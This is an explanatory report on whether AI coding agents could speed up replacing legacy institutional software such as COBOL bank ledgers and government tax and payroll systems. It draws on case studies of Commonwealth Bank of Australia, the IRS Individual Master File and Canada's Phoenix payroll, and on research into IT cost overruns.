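# Could AI coding agents rapidly rewrite legacy institutional software?

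## What legacy institutional software is and what replacing it involves

A legacy system is old software that an institution still depends on and finds hard to change or replace. Banks keep customers' balances on such systems, tax authorities process returns on them, and governments use them to run payrolls, clinics and dams. Many of the oldest run on a mainframe, a large central computer built for high volumes of transactions. A mainframe has its own operating system, databases and job schedulers. Programmers wrote much of the software for these machines in COBOL, a business programming language that dates from 1959 and is still in daily use.

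Institutions have spent decades trying to replace these systems, usually slowly and often without success. Writing the new code no longer has to be slow. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described two cases. In one, an engineer used Claude to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another, which produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks. In the other, a manager at the company moved a smaller program to a new language over a weekend and ended up with 165,000 lines. Neither program is the kind of system that holds bank deposits. Anthropic's customer guide, *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects*, puts the code work at months and adds that "change management still sets the pace". Anthropic sells the agents, so it has no commercial reason to understate what they can do. Cisco, the network-equipment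 maker, aims to use AI to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026).

A coding agent is an AI model that works on code over many steps with little human help. Given a program to rewrite, it searches and edits the files, runs the result, reads the error messages and tries again. As of late 2026, engineers run many agents at once. The weekend project used hundreds of them, with eight checkpoints, three rounds of hostile review and a final comparison of every command's output against the original's. The agents still make mistakes. Bun's new version passed every test that Bun had, but nineteen regressions (things that used to work and now did not) turned up afterwards, all since fixed. Weaker models can hardly do this work. When the testing company Vals AI had models rewrite working programs in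 another language, the nine lowest-ranked models all scored below 7%. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had become better at understanding and converting COBOL, though 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026) adds that experts still have to supervise the work.

Old systems cost a lot to run, few people can repair them, and some have security holes that only a replacement would fix. They also matter for takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability or economic effect. If institutions cannot rebuild their software much faster than before, AI's economic effect could lag behind its ability by years.

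### A bank's account ledger

One example of legacy institutional software is the system a bank uses to record how much money each customer has. When a customer pays by card, the card network sends the bank a request. A COBOL program on the bank's mainframe looks up the account in a database, checks that the balance covers the payment, sets the money aside and sends back an approval, all in a second or two. On IBM mainframes, a program called CICS usually manages these requests and starts the right COBOL program for each one.

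The rest of the work is done at night by batch jobs, programs that run on a schedule over many records at once. A bank may chain hundreds of them together. One job sorts the day's transactions by account, the next posts them to the balances, and others calculate interest, charge fees and print statements. Others write the settlement files for payment networks and the data extracts used in reports to regulators. Boing Boing's *Why COBOL will never die* (2020) describes these nightly runs as the point where big banks balance the day's books. Each job reads what an earlier one wrote, so they must run in order, and the whole chain has to finish before the next business day.

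Inside the programs are the business rules: conditions and calculations that the software enforces because of law, contract, policy or custom. Some are tiny. Suppose an account holds $1,250.00 and earns 3.65% a year, which is 0.01% a day. One day's interest is 12.5 cents. COBOL drops the half cent unless the programmer asks for rounding, so the customer gets 12 cents; a new program that rounds up would pay 13. A one-cent difference on a million accounts comes to $10,000 a night. (IBM counts exact decimal arithmetic among COBOL's main strengths. Other languages can do it too, but whoever rewrites the program has to know which rounding the old one used.)

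A commenter on Slashdot's *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021) describes credit-transaction code with a thousand conditional statements, covering everything from regional financial laws to the time-zone habits of people on either side of a river. The description is probably exaggerated, but such rules explain why a faithful rewrite tends to be as ugly as the original.

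Legacy software can run on new hardware. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists two Treasury tax-processing systems that are 59 and 51 years old. The oldest hardware is one year old in the first system and six months old in the second. The software has aged, and so has the pool of people who understand it.

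### How much of it remains

The most reliable figures come from counts of particular systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 24 federal agencies to each name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernize, scored the resulting 69 on attributes such as age, cost and security risk, and identified the worst 11. These are 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight of them use legacy programming languages. GAO had earlier classed 33% of the Internal Revenue Service's applications as legacy, but only 8% of its hardware. It also found that 105 of the Federal Aviation Administration's 138 air traffic control systems were unsustainable or potentially so.

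Nobody has a total for legacy software, even for the US government alone. Agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their IT budgets, on operations and maintenance in fiscal year 2025. That covers the upkeep of every existing system, including new ones, although people often quote such figures as the cost of legacy software. The White House budget office does not require agencies to separate legacy spending from the rest. Agencies also define "legacy" differently. The Department of Defense calls a system legacy when it is due to retire within three years, which leaves out old systems that nobody plans to retire. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2026 would require agencies to inventory every legacy system they use, according to CGI (2026), an IT contractor.

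The evidence for banks comes mostly from surveys. Computer Weekly's *UK banks still run software code written more than 60 years ago* reports that the consultancy Baringa surveyed senior managers at 200 UK banks and found that 16% rely on software from the 1960s and almost 40% maintain code from the 1970s. Half rely on software that only one or two employees understand, and those employees are at or near retirement age. Accenture's head of banking told Fortune (2023) that the core systems of "the vast majority of major banks" ultimately depend on COBOL. This is an informed opinion, but Accenture sells banks work on such systems.

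Worldwide estimates of how much COBOL is in use deserve much less trust. The largest comes from a survey that the research firm Vanson Bourne ran for Micro Focus, a seller of COBOL tools. Vanson Bourne's *Size of COBOL* (2022) reports more than 800 billion lines in use and says Micro Focus saw a chance to "own" the COBOL space by updating an old estimate. Mortimer and Airey's *How much COBOL is really out there?* (2024) describes the method. Respondents guessed how much COBOL their organizations had in production, and the researchers adjusted the guesses for how sure people felt, then weighted the results by Micro Focus's own estimates of the size of the market. The result was 775 to 850 billion lines, about 83% of them on IBM's main mainframe operating system. Such a narrow range is hard to believe when the inputs are guesses and a vendor's own market estimates. Planet Mainframe's *COBOL,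 the incessant number cruncher* gives the estimate of the Open Mainframe Project, an industry group, as 250 billion lines.

The older figure of 240 billion lines of COBOL is still in circulation but has even weaker support. A blog post, *How widely used is COBOL* (2009), credits it to a 1997 estimate by the research firm Gartner that the world had 300 billion lines of code, 80% of them COBOL. The blogger behind Cobsolete, who openly dislikes the language, traces the 300 billion to a Gartner forecast about the Year 2000 bug. According to the blogger, Gartner had put the cost of repairs at $300 billion, or $1 a line, and people later misread the dollars as lines. The blogger also traces several other popular COBOL statistics to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users by DataPro, a company that Gartner bought. People later repeated its findings as if they applied to all computer users. Some links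 in this reconstruction are guesses, and the Slashdot post that repeats much of it may well be by the same person.

| Popular claim | How the wording shifts | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL handles 95% of transactions | ATM withdrawals, card swipes or all in-person payments | The 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users |
| 30 billion COBOL transactions a day | First "CICS transactions", then "COBOL transactions" | An IBM figure of 20 billion from 1998, later raised |
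| 40% or 43% of banks run on COBOL | Banks, banking systems, online banking or "the global financial system" | No original count found |
| 80% of in-person card payments use COBOL | Little variation | No original count found |
| COBOL handles $3 trillion of commerce a day | $3 billion in IBM's version | No original count found |

The 43% figure shows how long such numbers can circulate. In *Anyone want to hire an old man who knows COBOL?* (2024), the banking commentator Skinner recalls quoting it seven years earlier. By 2024 *PC Magazine* was quoting it too, citing a 2022 journal article that is too recent to be Skinner's source. OpenAI used "about 40%" in its October 2026 announcement. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* is more careful than most and attributes these percentages to companies that earn money from keeping COBOL systems running.

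Hundreds of billions of lines is a fair guess for the world total, but no more exact figure is justified. The total hardly affects how quickly any one institution can replace its software, since a bank, for example, has to deal only with its own code.

### The choices

An institution with an aging ledger can do six things, and most large ones do several at once.

An institution can leave the system alone. This choice is more popular than talk of crisis suggests. In Mortimer and Airey's slides, 52% of respondents expected their COBOL applications to last at least another decade, and 48% expected the amount of COBOL to grow within a year. Coding agents could make this choice easier to sustain, since a model that reads COBOL well can do some of the work of retiring programmers.

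A bank can add new interfaces around its old system. The phone app then shows a modern screen, while a layer of newer software passes each request to the old program and translates the reply. The ledger itself doesn't change and still runs on its overnight schedule.

The bank can move the system unchanged to new hardware, for instance by compiling the same COBOL to run on ordinary servers or in the cloud. This removes the mainframe bill but keeps every line of the code, and the bank has to replace the mainframe's transaction manager and job scheduler.

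The bank can port the system, which means rewriting it in another language with the aim of keeping its behavior. The old program supplies the right answers, so the bank can check the new one by running both on the same accounts. Any difference is either a mistake or something to explain. An agent can run this check by itself thousands of times, which makes porting the natural job for it.

An institution can redesign the system so that, for example, deposits post at once instead of overnight. This brings larger benefits than a faithful port, which keeps the old system's behavior. GAO notes that the tax service's master file of individual taxpayers cannot give staff a real-time view of an account, and a faithful port would keep that limit. But when the behavior is meant to change, the old program is no longer the standard for what is correct, so people have to decide that rule by rule.

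The bank can instead buy a package, which is software that a vendor sells to many institutions. It then writes much less code, but it has to change its own practices to suit the product or pay to have the product altered. It still has to make its records fit the new database.

### The steps of a replacement

For a port, a redesign or a package, the work runs roughly like this:

1. Find out what the old system does. Staff and tools read the code, trace which jobs feed which, and recover the business rules, including those that no document mentions.
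2. Write the new code, or configure the package.
3. Test it. For a port this means comparing old and new results on the same inputs, down to the half cent of interest.
4. Move the data. Decades of account records have to go into a new format without loss, and some of them will contain errors that the old programs had learned to tolerate.
5. Switch over. Cutover is the moment when live work moves from the old system to the new one. Before it, a cautious bank runs both side by side for a while. It also needs a way back.
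6. Win approval. Regulators, auditors and the payment networks on the other end of those nightly files may all have to be satisfied. This comes last on the list because it can hold up the cutover, but the conversations start much earlier.

A bank can go through the sequence once for the whole ledger, or repeat it for one product or group of customers at a time. Repeating it limits the damage from any single mistake, but the bank has to keep the old and new systems synchronized for longer.

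Translating code is only part of replacing a legacy system. Thomas (2026), a senior vice president at IBM, argued in February, when AI tools for COBOL were in the news, that translating code is different from modernizing a platform, and that most enterprises run into trouble with the work translation leaves undone. IBM has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the platform. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics* nevertheless finds the objection reasonable, noting that a migration must also replace the middleware that carries messages between programs, the data formats, the compliance controls and the disaster recovery arrangements.

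## How large replacement projects have turned out

Before coding agents, most IT projects finished near or under budget, but a minority cost several times what was planned. Many projects to replace old core systems were never finished. This record gives a base rate for what to expect of the next project before looking at its details.

### Cost overruns

Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, who study large projects at Oxford, have assembled some of the largest datasets on them. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), they examined 1,471 projects, mostly run by American public agencies. The average project went 27% over budget, but one in six went over budget by 200% on average and took almost 70% longer than planned. The clothing company Levi Strauss began a $5 million project that led to a $192.5 million charge against its earnings.

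*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers a later, larger sample of 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with cost data for 4,677. On average, a project cost 1.8 times its estimate. But the median project came in almost exactly on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns. The worst case, a job to customize workflow software, had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

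One large overrun can pull the mean far above the median. If ten projects each have a budget of $10 million, and nine finish on budget while the tenth costs $90 million, the median ratio of cost to budget is 1.0 and the mean is 1.8. A manager who adds the average overrun of 80% to every budget will have $8 million too much for each of the nine and be $72 million short on the tenth.

In the real sample, 495 projects (about 11%) fell in the tail, at more than double their estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that costs in this range follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. On their fitted curve, the chance that a project that has already cost twice its estimate will end up costing more than *x* times the estimate is (*x*/2) to the power −1.3. That gives about one chance in eight of passing ten times the estimate, and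 one in twenty of passing twenty times. More projects passed ten times their estimates than the curve predicts.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that IT had the fattest tail of cost overruns. According to Percival's summary, *When IT Projects Go Wild*, only 41% of the 5,360 IT projects went over budget, a smaller share than for most other types (97% of nuclear power projects did). But 18% of the IT projects went over by more than 50%, and those averaged an overrun of 453%.

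The 2025 paper also concludes that IT cost risk has an infinite mean. This is a property of the fitted curve, since no real project costs an infinite amount. In practice it means that the average never settles down: each larger sample is likely to include some new disaster that pulls it up. (The 2022 curve did have a finite mean. The two papers write the exponent differently, but even on the same scale the newer tail is fatter.)

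Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest in the 2022 paper that software projects behave this way because trouble spreads between connected parts. They simulated a project with 300 components, about half of them unconnected to anything and one connected to 75 others. In each run, a randomly chosen component overran and passed the same overrun to every component that depended on it, and those components passed it on in turn. Over 5,000 runs, total costs had a fat tail like the one in the real project data. The simulation shows only that this mechanism could be responsible, because the researchers chose the connections and assumed that overruns spread at full strength. Still, the mechanism fits a bank's chain of nightly batch jobs fairly well.

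These figures are an imperfect guide to replacing legacy systems. The samples contain only finished projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms approached for the 2022 paper agreed to provide data. Both facts probably make the record look better than it is. The samples also cover every kind of IT project, and half of those in the 2022 paper were estimated to cost $700,000 or less. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* reports that projects with initial budgets above $15 million ran 45% over budget on average and delivered 56% less value than predicted.

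Projects also run late, though schedule overruns are less extreme than cost overruns. In *Overspend?* (2013), which covers the public sector, the typical project came in on budget but took 24% longer than planned. The outliers, 18% of the total, went 130% over budget and 41% over schedule. The risk of becoming an outlier rose with each extra year a project lasted. If that relationship is causal, coding agents could make projects safer by shortening them. But long projects also tend to be more complicated, and coding agents don't change that.

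### What happened to the federal government's worst systems

Project data can understate how long an institution waits for a new system. If an agency abandons one attempt and starts another, the first drops out of the sample and the second begins with a new schedule. GAO has avoided this problem by following a fixed list of old systems.

In 2019 GAO reviewed 65 legacy systems that agencies considered most in need of modernization and picked the ten most critical. These ten were about 8 to 51 years old and cost $337 million a year to run. By February 2025 agencies reported that they had finished modernizing three of the ten. They had finished 28 of the full 65, were still working on 34 and had not begun three.

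The three successful projects involved systems that were 14, 17 and 34 years old in 2019. Four others involved systems that were 45 or older, and none of those projects was finished. The Department of Health and Human Services expects to complete its replacement in 2035, five years later than it first planned. Ten systems are too few to prove that age is the obstacle, but fifty years of accumulated rules probably make some difference.

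Two of the ten were still among the 11 worst systems GAO identified in 2025. Only three of those 11 have a complete modernization plan. The Defense Department's contract management system is now 60 years old. The department wrote a plan in 2015 to modernize it but never got the money to carry it out.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has made four attempts since 2001 to modernize its health-records system, and abandoned the first three because of poor planning, high costs and slow delivery. The fourth began in 2017 and reached five medical centers by 2022. The department paused the rollout in April 2023 after veterans and clinicians complained that the system did not meet their expectations, and has since begun to resume it. At the Federal Aviation Administration, modernization projects take more than 12 years on average after they have been planned. GAO attributes this partly to the agency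 not always dividing the work into manageable pieces.

### The Individual Master File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system that dates from the 1960s. The IRS has been trying to replace it for about 25 years.

The Customer Account Data Engine (CADE) was meant to be faster and more secure than the old file. The IRS launched it between fiscal years 1999 and 2002 as part of a wider modernization program, whose funding peaked at $406 million in 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The agency gave up on CADE in 2009 and moved on to a successor, CADE 2, according to *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, by the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group.

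Much of the old file's code is in assembly language, which spells out individual machine instructions and is harder to read than COBOL. As part of CADE 2, the IRS wanted to re-engineer this code in Java. In April 2016, it chartered a project to build the new processing engine, according to Tax Notes' *IRS Properly Monitoring Code Conversion Project, TIGTA Says*. To limit the risk, it split CADE 2 into stages called transition states.

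Eight years later, the IRS was testing the new engine and hoped to switch in time for the next tax season, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024). That September, Commissioner Danny Werfel postponed the switch "out of an abundance of caution", according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024). Potomac Officers Club's *Digital Modernization* gives fiscal 2028 as the target for retiring the old file altogether.

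The IRS then lost many of the people who would have done the work. Its IT department shrank by 31% in 2025, and the agency dissolved the office that helped oversee modernization, according to MeriTalk. In a privacy assessment approved in May 2026, the IRS (2026) still described the Individual Master File as a core tax processing system.

The port took about eight years from charter to testing, and two years after that the old system was still in use. Coding agents could plausibly have made the first eight years much shorter, but it is less clear whether they would have shortened the last two. Tax season comes once a year, so a missed switch can easily delay the change by a full year. The software also has to keep changing in the meantime. The IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* lists updates for new legislation, new interest rates and each new filing season. However,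 Werfel's caution may have been partly due to faults in the new engine, which agents can help find and fix.

The IRS has also struggled to turn off smaller systems. In January 2015 it began a program to consolidate more than 60 case management systems. A 2025 audit by its inspector general, TIGTA's *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun*, found that the IRS had not switched off any legacy systems under the program. The IRS's investment plan does list one retirement in fiscal 2025, of a product called Entellitrak. Until an agency retires an old system, it has to pay for both that system and its replacement.

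### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its core banking system. In 2008 it hired the software company SAP and the consultancy Accenture to replace systems that had been in place for over 45 years, according to Finextra's *CBA selects SAP for core banking overhaul*. The budget was A$580 million over four years, and the bank had already spent two years preparing. It was buying packaged software and redesigning its operations at the same time, because it wanted transactions to post immediately instead of overnight.

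Commonwealth Bank ran the project itself. CIO New Zealand's *Commonwealth Bank overhaul taps SAP and Accenture* describes SAP and Accenture as contractors under the bank's own IT division, whereas outside firms usually led similar projects. The board reviewed progress every quarter. The bank also moved its accounts in phases and kept its existing customer-service and internet systems, so fewer things changed at once.

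Halfway through its A$580 million modernisation, Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) reported that it was ahead of schedule, according to iTnews' *CBA $580m modernisation ahead of schedule*. Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket* reports that the bank later raised the budget to A$1.1 billion and extended the work by a year. Adding two subsidiary banks to the project accounted for A$150 million of the increase. In Banking Day's *IT overhaul working for CBA*, chief executive Ralph Norris explained some of the rest by saying that some of the 45-year-old systems "were doing things we really didn't know they were doing". SAP was also changing its product while the bank installed it, and the bank decided to add a new teller system and a new payments hub.

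Executives at Commonwealth Bank of Australia told investors that getting the new software was easier than moving records and operations off a complicated old system without disrupting customers, according to iTnews' *CBA unfazed by non-exclusive core banking deal*. In 2012 a new chief executive, Ian Narev, declared the project complete, with all retail and business deposit and transaction accounts on the new platform, according to iTnews' *CommBank declares core bank overhaul complete*. Narev later said the project had cost A$1.1 billion and taken six years and 1,500 people, as reported in Banking Day's *CBA on the IT edge*.

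It is hard to judge how much credit the bank's methods deserve. Most of what is known comes from its own executives, and one success isn't enough to distinguish the effect of good management from that of being willing to spend nearly twice the original budget. The six-year timeline looks fairly normal for a bank that completes such a project. Bendigo Bank (2025), a smaller Australian bank, also took six years to go from eight core systems to one, finishing in December 2025.

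Commonwealth Bank has since moved the platform again, this time to the cloud. The bank's *Align, focus and believe* (2026) describes an 18-month migration that followed a multi-year evaluation. Testing involved 54 crews, and the team held five dress rehearsals for the cutover instead of the planned three. The core was fully offline for three hours during the cutover. The bank had allowed eight, and organizations of similar size had taken more than 30. Coding probably did not take up most of the 18 months, because the bank was moving a vendor's product to new infrastructure, not writing a new ledger.

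### Do 70% of modernizations fail?

McKinsey consultants Friese, Kube and colleagues estimate in *How to get a core banking transformation right* that only about 30% of core banking transformations over the past decade completed a full migration of ledgers and products to a new system. This is one version of the figure behind a claim that people who sell modernization services often make, that 70% of such projects fail. The other 70% may not all have failed, because a bank that moved its main products but left a few old loans on the mainframe would not have completed a full migration.

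Other failure rates come from the Standish Group, a research company that publishes the CHAOS reports on IT projects. *Stakeholders’ different perspectives of critical success and risk factors* (Scheepers and Whelpton, 2018) repeats the best-known recent figure, from the 2013 edition, that only 39% of projects succeeded. Standish counted a project as a success if it was on time, on budget and had the planned features. This largely measures how accurate the original estimate was, so a manager who pads the budget will succeed more often than an equally good one who doesn't. A project can also count as a success even if nobody wants the system it produced.

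Researchers have criticized the CHAOS figures for years. *Double Whammy* (2013) calls the CHAOS report "now infamous" and cites other studies that put average cost overruns at a much lower 33–34%. *Double Whammy* also has a statistical problem. It advises that a project 20% over budget at its midpoint should expect to finish 540% over, because 20 to the power 2.1 is about 540. If the same overrun is entered as 0.2 instead of 20, the formula predicts a final overrun of about 3%.

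Far fewer projects are cancelled. In the interview *Jurgen Laartz and Alexander Budzier on Why Large IT Projects Fail* (Blumen, 2016), Budzier cited surveys in which organizations terminated 8–10% of projects outright.

Commonwealth Bank's replacement project fails by Standish's standard because it finished about a year late and 90% over its original budget. That overrun also puts it among the 18% of IT projects that run more than half over budget. Most people would still call it a success, because the bank moved its deposit accounts, switched to real-time processing and was still building on the platform more than a decade later.

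For legacy systems, GAO's count is a better base rate than any of the 70% claims because it covers a fixed list of systems at named agencies. In just under six years, agencies finished replacing 43% of the systems they had given top priority for replacement, and 30% of the most critical ones. Most of the other projects are unfinished but have not been cancelled.

### How much of the cost was coding?

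Good cost breakdowns are scarce. The closest to one for these two cases is Commonwealth Bank's original budget, which CIO New Zealand splits into A$450 million of capital investment and A$130 million for areas including support costs such as training. So 22% of the budget was for things other than building the system. The remaining 78% presumably had to cover software, configuration, data migration and testing as well as coding, so coding's share would have been well below that.

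The bank bought its ledger from SAP instead of writing one, and the project still cost A$1.1 billion. Programmers had to connect the new software to the systems around it and move the old records across, and agents could speed up that work too. But a large replacement can be slow and expensive even when somebody else has already written most of the code.

The IRS had more code to write, and an institution that ports its own software has more to gain from agents than one that installs a package. Lower programming costs may also change that choice, since banks bought packages partly because writing a new core was expensive.

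### Where the trouble arose

The table below matches documented problems to the steps of a replacement. Some caused a project to fail, while others only delayed one that later succeeded. The table can't show how common each problem is. The entries for federal agencies other than the IRS come from GAO. The table leaves out better-known disasters that would add to several rows, such as Canada's Phoenix payroll system, the British bank TSB's migration and the Australian stock exchange's attempt to replace its CHESS system.

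| Step | What went wrong | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the old system does | Old programs did things that nobody knew about | Commonwealth Bank, 2008–2012 |
| Writing or configuring the new system | The vendor changed its product during installation, and the bank added functions | Commonwealth Bank, 2008–2012 |
| Testing | Test environments were unstable, and the team needed two extra rehearsals | Commonwealth Bank's move to the cloud |
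| Moving the data | Migrating records was harder than getting the software | Commonwealth Bank, 2008–2012 |
| Switching over | Users found that the new system fell short, so the rollout stopped | Veterans Affairs |
| Switching over | The agency postponed the switch past a tax season | IRS |
| Winning approval and dealing with outside parties | The finish date depends on how many tribal and urban Indian organizations take part | Health and Human Services |
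| All steps | The department could not get funding for its plan | Defense |
| All steps | Too few staff, with too much work each, delayed the retirement of two old systems | Federal Student Aid |

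## Finding out what the old system does

Most teams replacing a legacy system should expect surprises like those Commonwealth Bank found in its old programs, because programmers have usually changed the code for decades without updating its documentation. So the team first has to write down what the old system does, in enough detail to build and check a new one.

### From a list of programs to a list of rules

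The team starts with an inventory, which for a bank's ledger covers every program, database, file and screen, plus the scripts that set which programs the mainframe runs each night and in what order (written in Job Control Language, or JCL, on IBM mainframes). The team then checks logs to see which programs still run. The logs need to go back at least a year, because a program that prints annual tax statements could look unused in a shorter log.

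Next the team maps the dependencies. Some are easy to find, because one program calls another by name. Others are hidden in shared files. Even if the interest job and the statement job never call each other, changing the layout of a file they both use will break the statement job. *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), Anthropic's post on its agents, attributes much of the risk in replacing COBOL to hidden connections like these.

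The team then extracts the business rules by turning conditions and calculations into plain sentences and noting which lines of code each came from. COBOL makes this awkward because it keeps the definitions of data apart from the instructions that use them. In the earlier half-cent example, the instruction may only multiply the balance by the rate. The half cent disappears because a definition, possibly thousands of lines away, gives the interest field only two decimal places, so an analyst who reads the calculation alone will miss the rule.

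Some behavior isn't in the source code. Asa Kalavade, who leads a modernization service at Amazon Web Services, explains in *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world* (reposted by HKU SPACE) that the same COBOL can round numbers differently depending on the compiler and the system it runs on. The team has to record those details too, or run the old program and see what it does.

It is harder to separate the rules that somebody intended from accidents that people have come to rely on. Suppose a bank's entry screen refuses transfers of $100,000 or more because a programmer in 1978 left room for only five digits before the decimal point. Nobody chose that limit, but staff now handle larger transfers by hand and phone the customer first, which catches a few frauds. A new system with a wider field would remove both the limit and the phone call. An analyst reading the code can find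 the limit, but can't tell whether anyone wanted it or what procedures staff have since added because of it.

The team therefore has to go through the rules with the people who do the work. Google Cloud's *Extract business rules*, the documentation for a tool that does this kind of analysis, advises customers to drop rules that no longer matter and validate the rest with the owners of each business process before modernizing.

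### Canada's Phoenix payroll

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It bought PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll package, and hired IBM to adapt it into a system called Phoenix. Phoenix had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). The rules came from more than 105 collective agreements with unions and from other employment contracts. Phoenix also had to exchange data with 34 personnel systems. To handle the rules and the data exchange, the project added more than 200 custom programs to PeopleSoft.

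Much of the old payroll process relied on people rather than software. About 2,000 pay advisors entered changes, corrected errors and carried out many steps by hand. The government eliminated about 1,200 of their positions and replaced them with 460 at a new pay center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Many of the experienced advisors did not move there. Before the change, an advisor handled an average of 184 employees' files, and the plan assumed 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015, seven months before the launch, advisors in Miramichi could manage about 150. An official later told a parliamentary committee that the job cuts had led to a "loss of critical capacity and expertise", according to openparliament.ca.

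The government also knowingly left out functions that the new software needed. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces this to 2012, when IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million, C$119 million more than the approved budget. The executives in charge removed or deferred more than 100 important functions instead of asking for more money. One was processing retroactive pay, which employees are owed when a union agreement takes effect from a date before its signing. Another was automatically calculating raises for people who temporarily fill a superior's job.

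The department in charge had listed 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. The auditors checked 111 of them and found 30 missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed testing and had not been retested. The department never showed the full list to the client departments the auditors examined, so people with long experience of difficult pay cases had no chance to point out what was missing. It also cancelled a pilot with one department because the software had major defects and there was no time to reschedule.

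Phoenix went live in two waves in February and April 2016. A year later, 51% of employees had an error in their paychecks. Outstanding pay requests at the departments that used the pay center rose from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the department in charge took four months to recognize it had a serious problem and about another year to understand it better.

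Ignorance of the old system explains only part of this. The executives knew that Phoenix couldn't process retroactive pay, because they had removed that function themselves. A perfect list of rules would not have saved a project whose managers were willing to launch anyway. But the executives do seem to have misjudged how much the payroll depended on the advisors' experience. Coding agents might have helped with the budget, since cheaper programming would have left less reason to drop functions. They would not have stopped the government from letting experienced advisors go before anyone had recorded what they knew.

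The Phoenix project cost C$310 million and was supposed to save C$70 million a year. PIPSC's *Ten years after Phoenix*, from a union of federal professionals, puts spending on the failures since 2017 at nearly C$5 billion. The union has an interest in a high number, but the Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* also reports high spending, at C$937.5 million for that year alone, including some ordinary payroll work.

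Canada is replacing Phoenix with another package, Dayforce. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) puts the preliminary cost estimate at more than C$4.2 billion, excluding important costs that departments will face in the move. Planning is due to last until June 2027. The first three organizations are supposed to go live in the 2027–28 fiscal year, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). Every department should be on Dayforce by March 2031, according to Global News (2026), which would be 15 years after Phoenix was launched.

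One of the main lessons the government drew from Phoenix was to simplify the pay rules before installing new software, but it has made slow progress. In 2022 officials identified several more areas to simplify, including pay for temporary promotions. By September 2025 they had made a proposal to the unions in only one of those areas and had not reached agreement on any. The new system therefore has to handle the old rules. Dayforce is building nine extensions for requirements specific to the government. Public Services and Procurement Canada gives temporary promotions and retroactive pay, two areas where the Phoenix executives had dropped functions, as examples of rules that will not change.

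People still do most of the work by hand. In the four weeks to March 25, 2026, the pay center processed 104,000 transactions, 79,000 of them manually. Another 206,000 were waiting, and 92,000 of those were more than a year old. If the government doesn't clear the old cases before it switches to Dayforce, errors in them could carry over.

### How much faster AI makes the analysis

*Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) describes a tool that reads two old business languages, COBOL and PL/I, and reports results from 3.4 million lines of a financial company's COBOL and job scripts. A conventional parser first breaks up each program and records its calls, conditions and data flows. An OpenAI model then turns that record into business rules and requirement documents, and the tool links each rule to the code behind it. Kalohia found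 that the tool made the analysis 3.2 to 3.3 times as fast as doing it by hand.

This ratio depends on how fast people work by hand, which Kalohia probably did not measure. The manual speed is 312.5 lines an hour, or exactly 2,500 lines in an eight-hour day, for online programs, batch programs and transaction code. Analysts are unlikely to work at the same speed on all three, so the figure looks like a planning assumption. The tool's speed, around 1,000 lines an hour, varies a little more, but the hours behind it are all round numbers. In total, the tool cut the work from 10,886 hours to 3,320, or from about six person-years to two.

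The tool made slightly more mistakes than people did. Across all the code, Kalohia counted 5,950 errors in the tool's analysis and 5,492 in the manual one. Experts also checked a sample of 158 of the 881 programs, using 984 rules as a reference set, and agreement was 93%. Kalohia lists missed rules among the tool's main weaknesses but does not count them. That count would be more useful than the speed figure, because reviewers can correct a wrong rule when they read it, but they can't tell from the tool's output that a rule is missing.

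Kalohia has a commercial interest in the result, having also presented the tool in a marketing article for the software company EPAM, *Using GenAI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL Code and PL/I* (Kalohia and Liubushak, 2025). Even so, speedups above 3.3 are probably possible, because the tool makes only about four model calls per program, while a coding agent can run the program, test its own explanation and go back to the code. Other vendors report larger gains. Kalavade writes that the Brazilian bank Itaú cut the time for discovery and testing by more than 90%, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

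*CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem behind the missing half cent. It describes a system that summarizes a section of COBOL (a named block of instructions) together with the data definitions it uses, so that the summary can mention field widths, decimal places and possible overflows. Many companies want to keep their code in-house, so the researchers trained small models that a company can run on its own machines. Hardly any public COBOL comes with good descriptions, so they had a larger model write COBOL solutions to thousands of programming exercises and kept the 3,764 that compiled and passed all their tests. From these they trained one small model to explain data fields and another to write the summaries.

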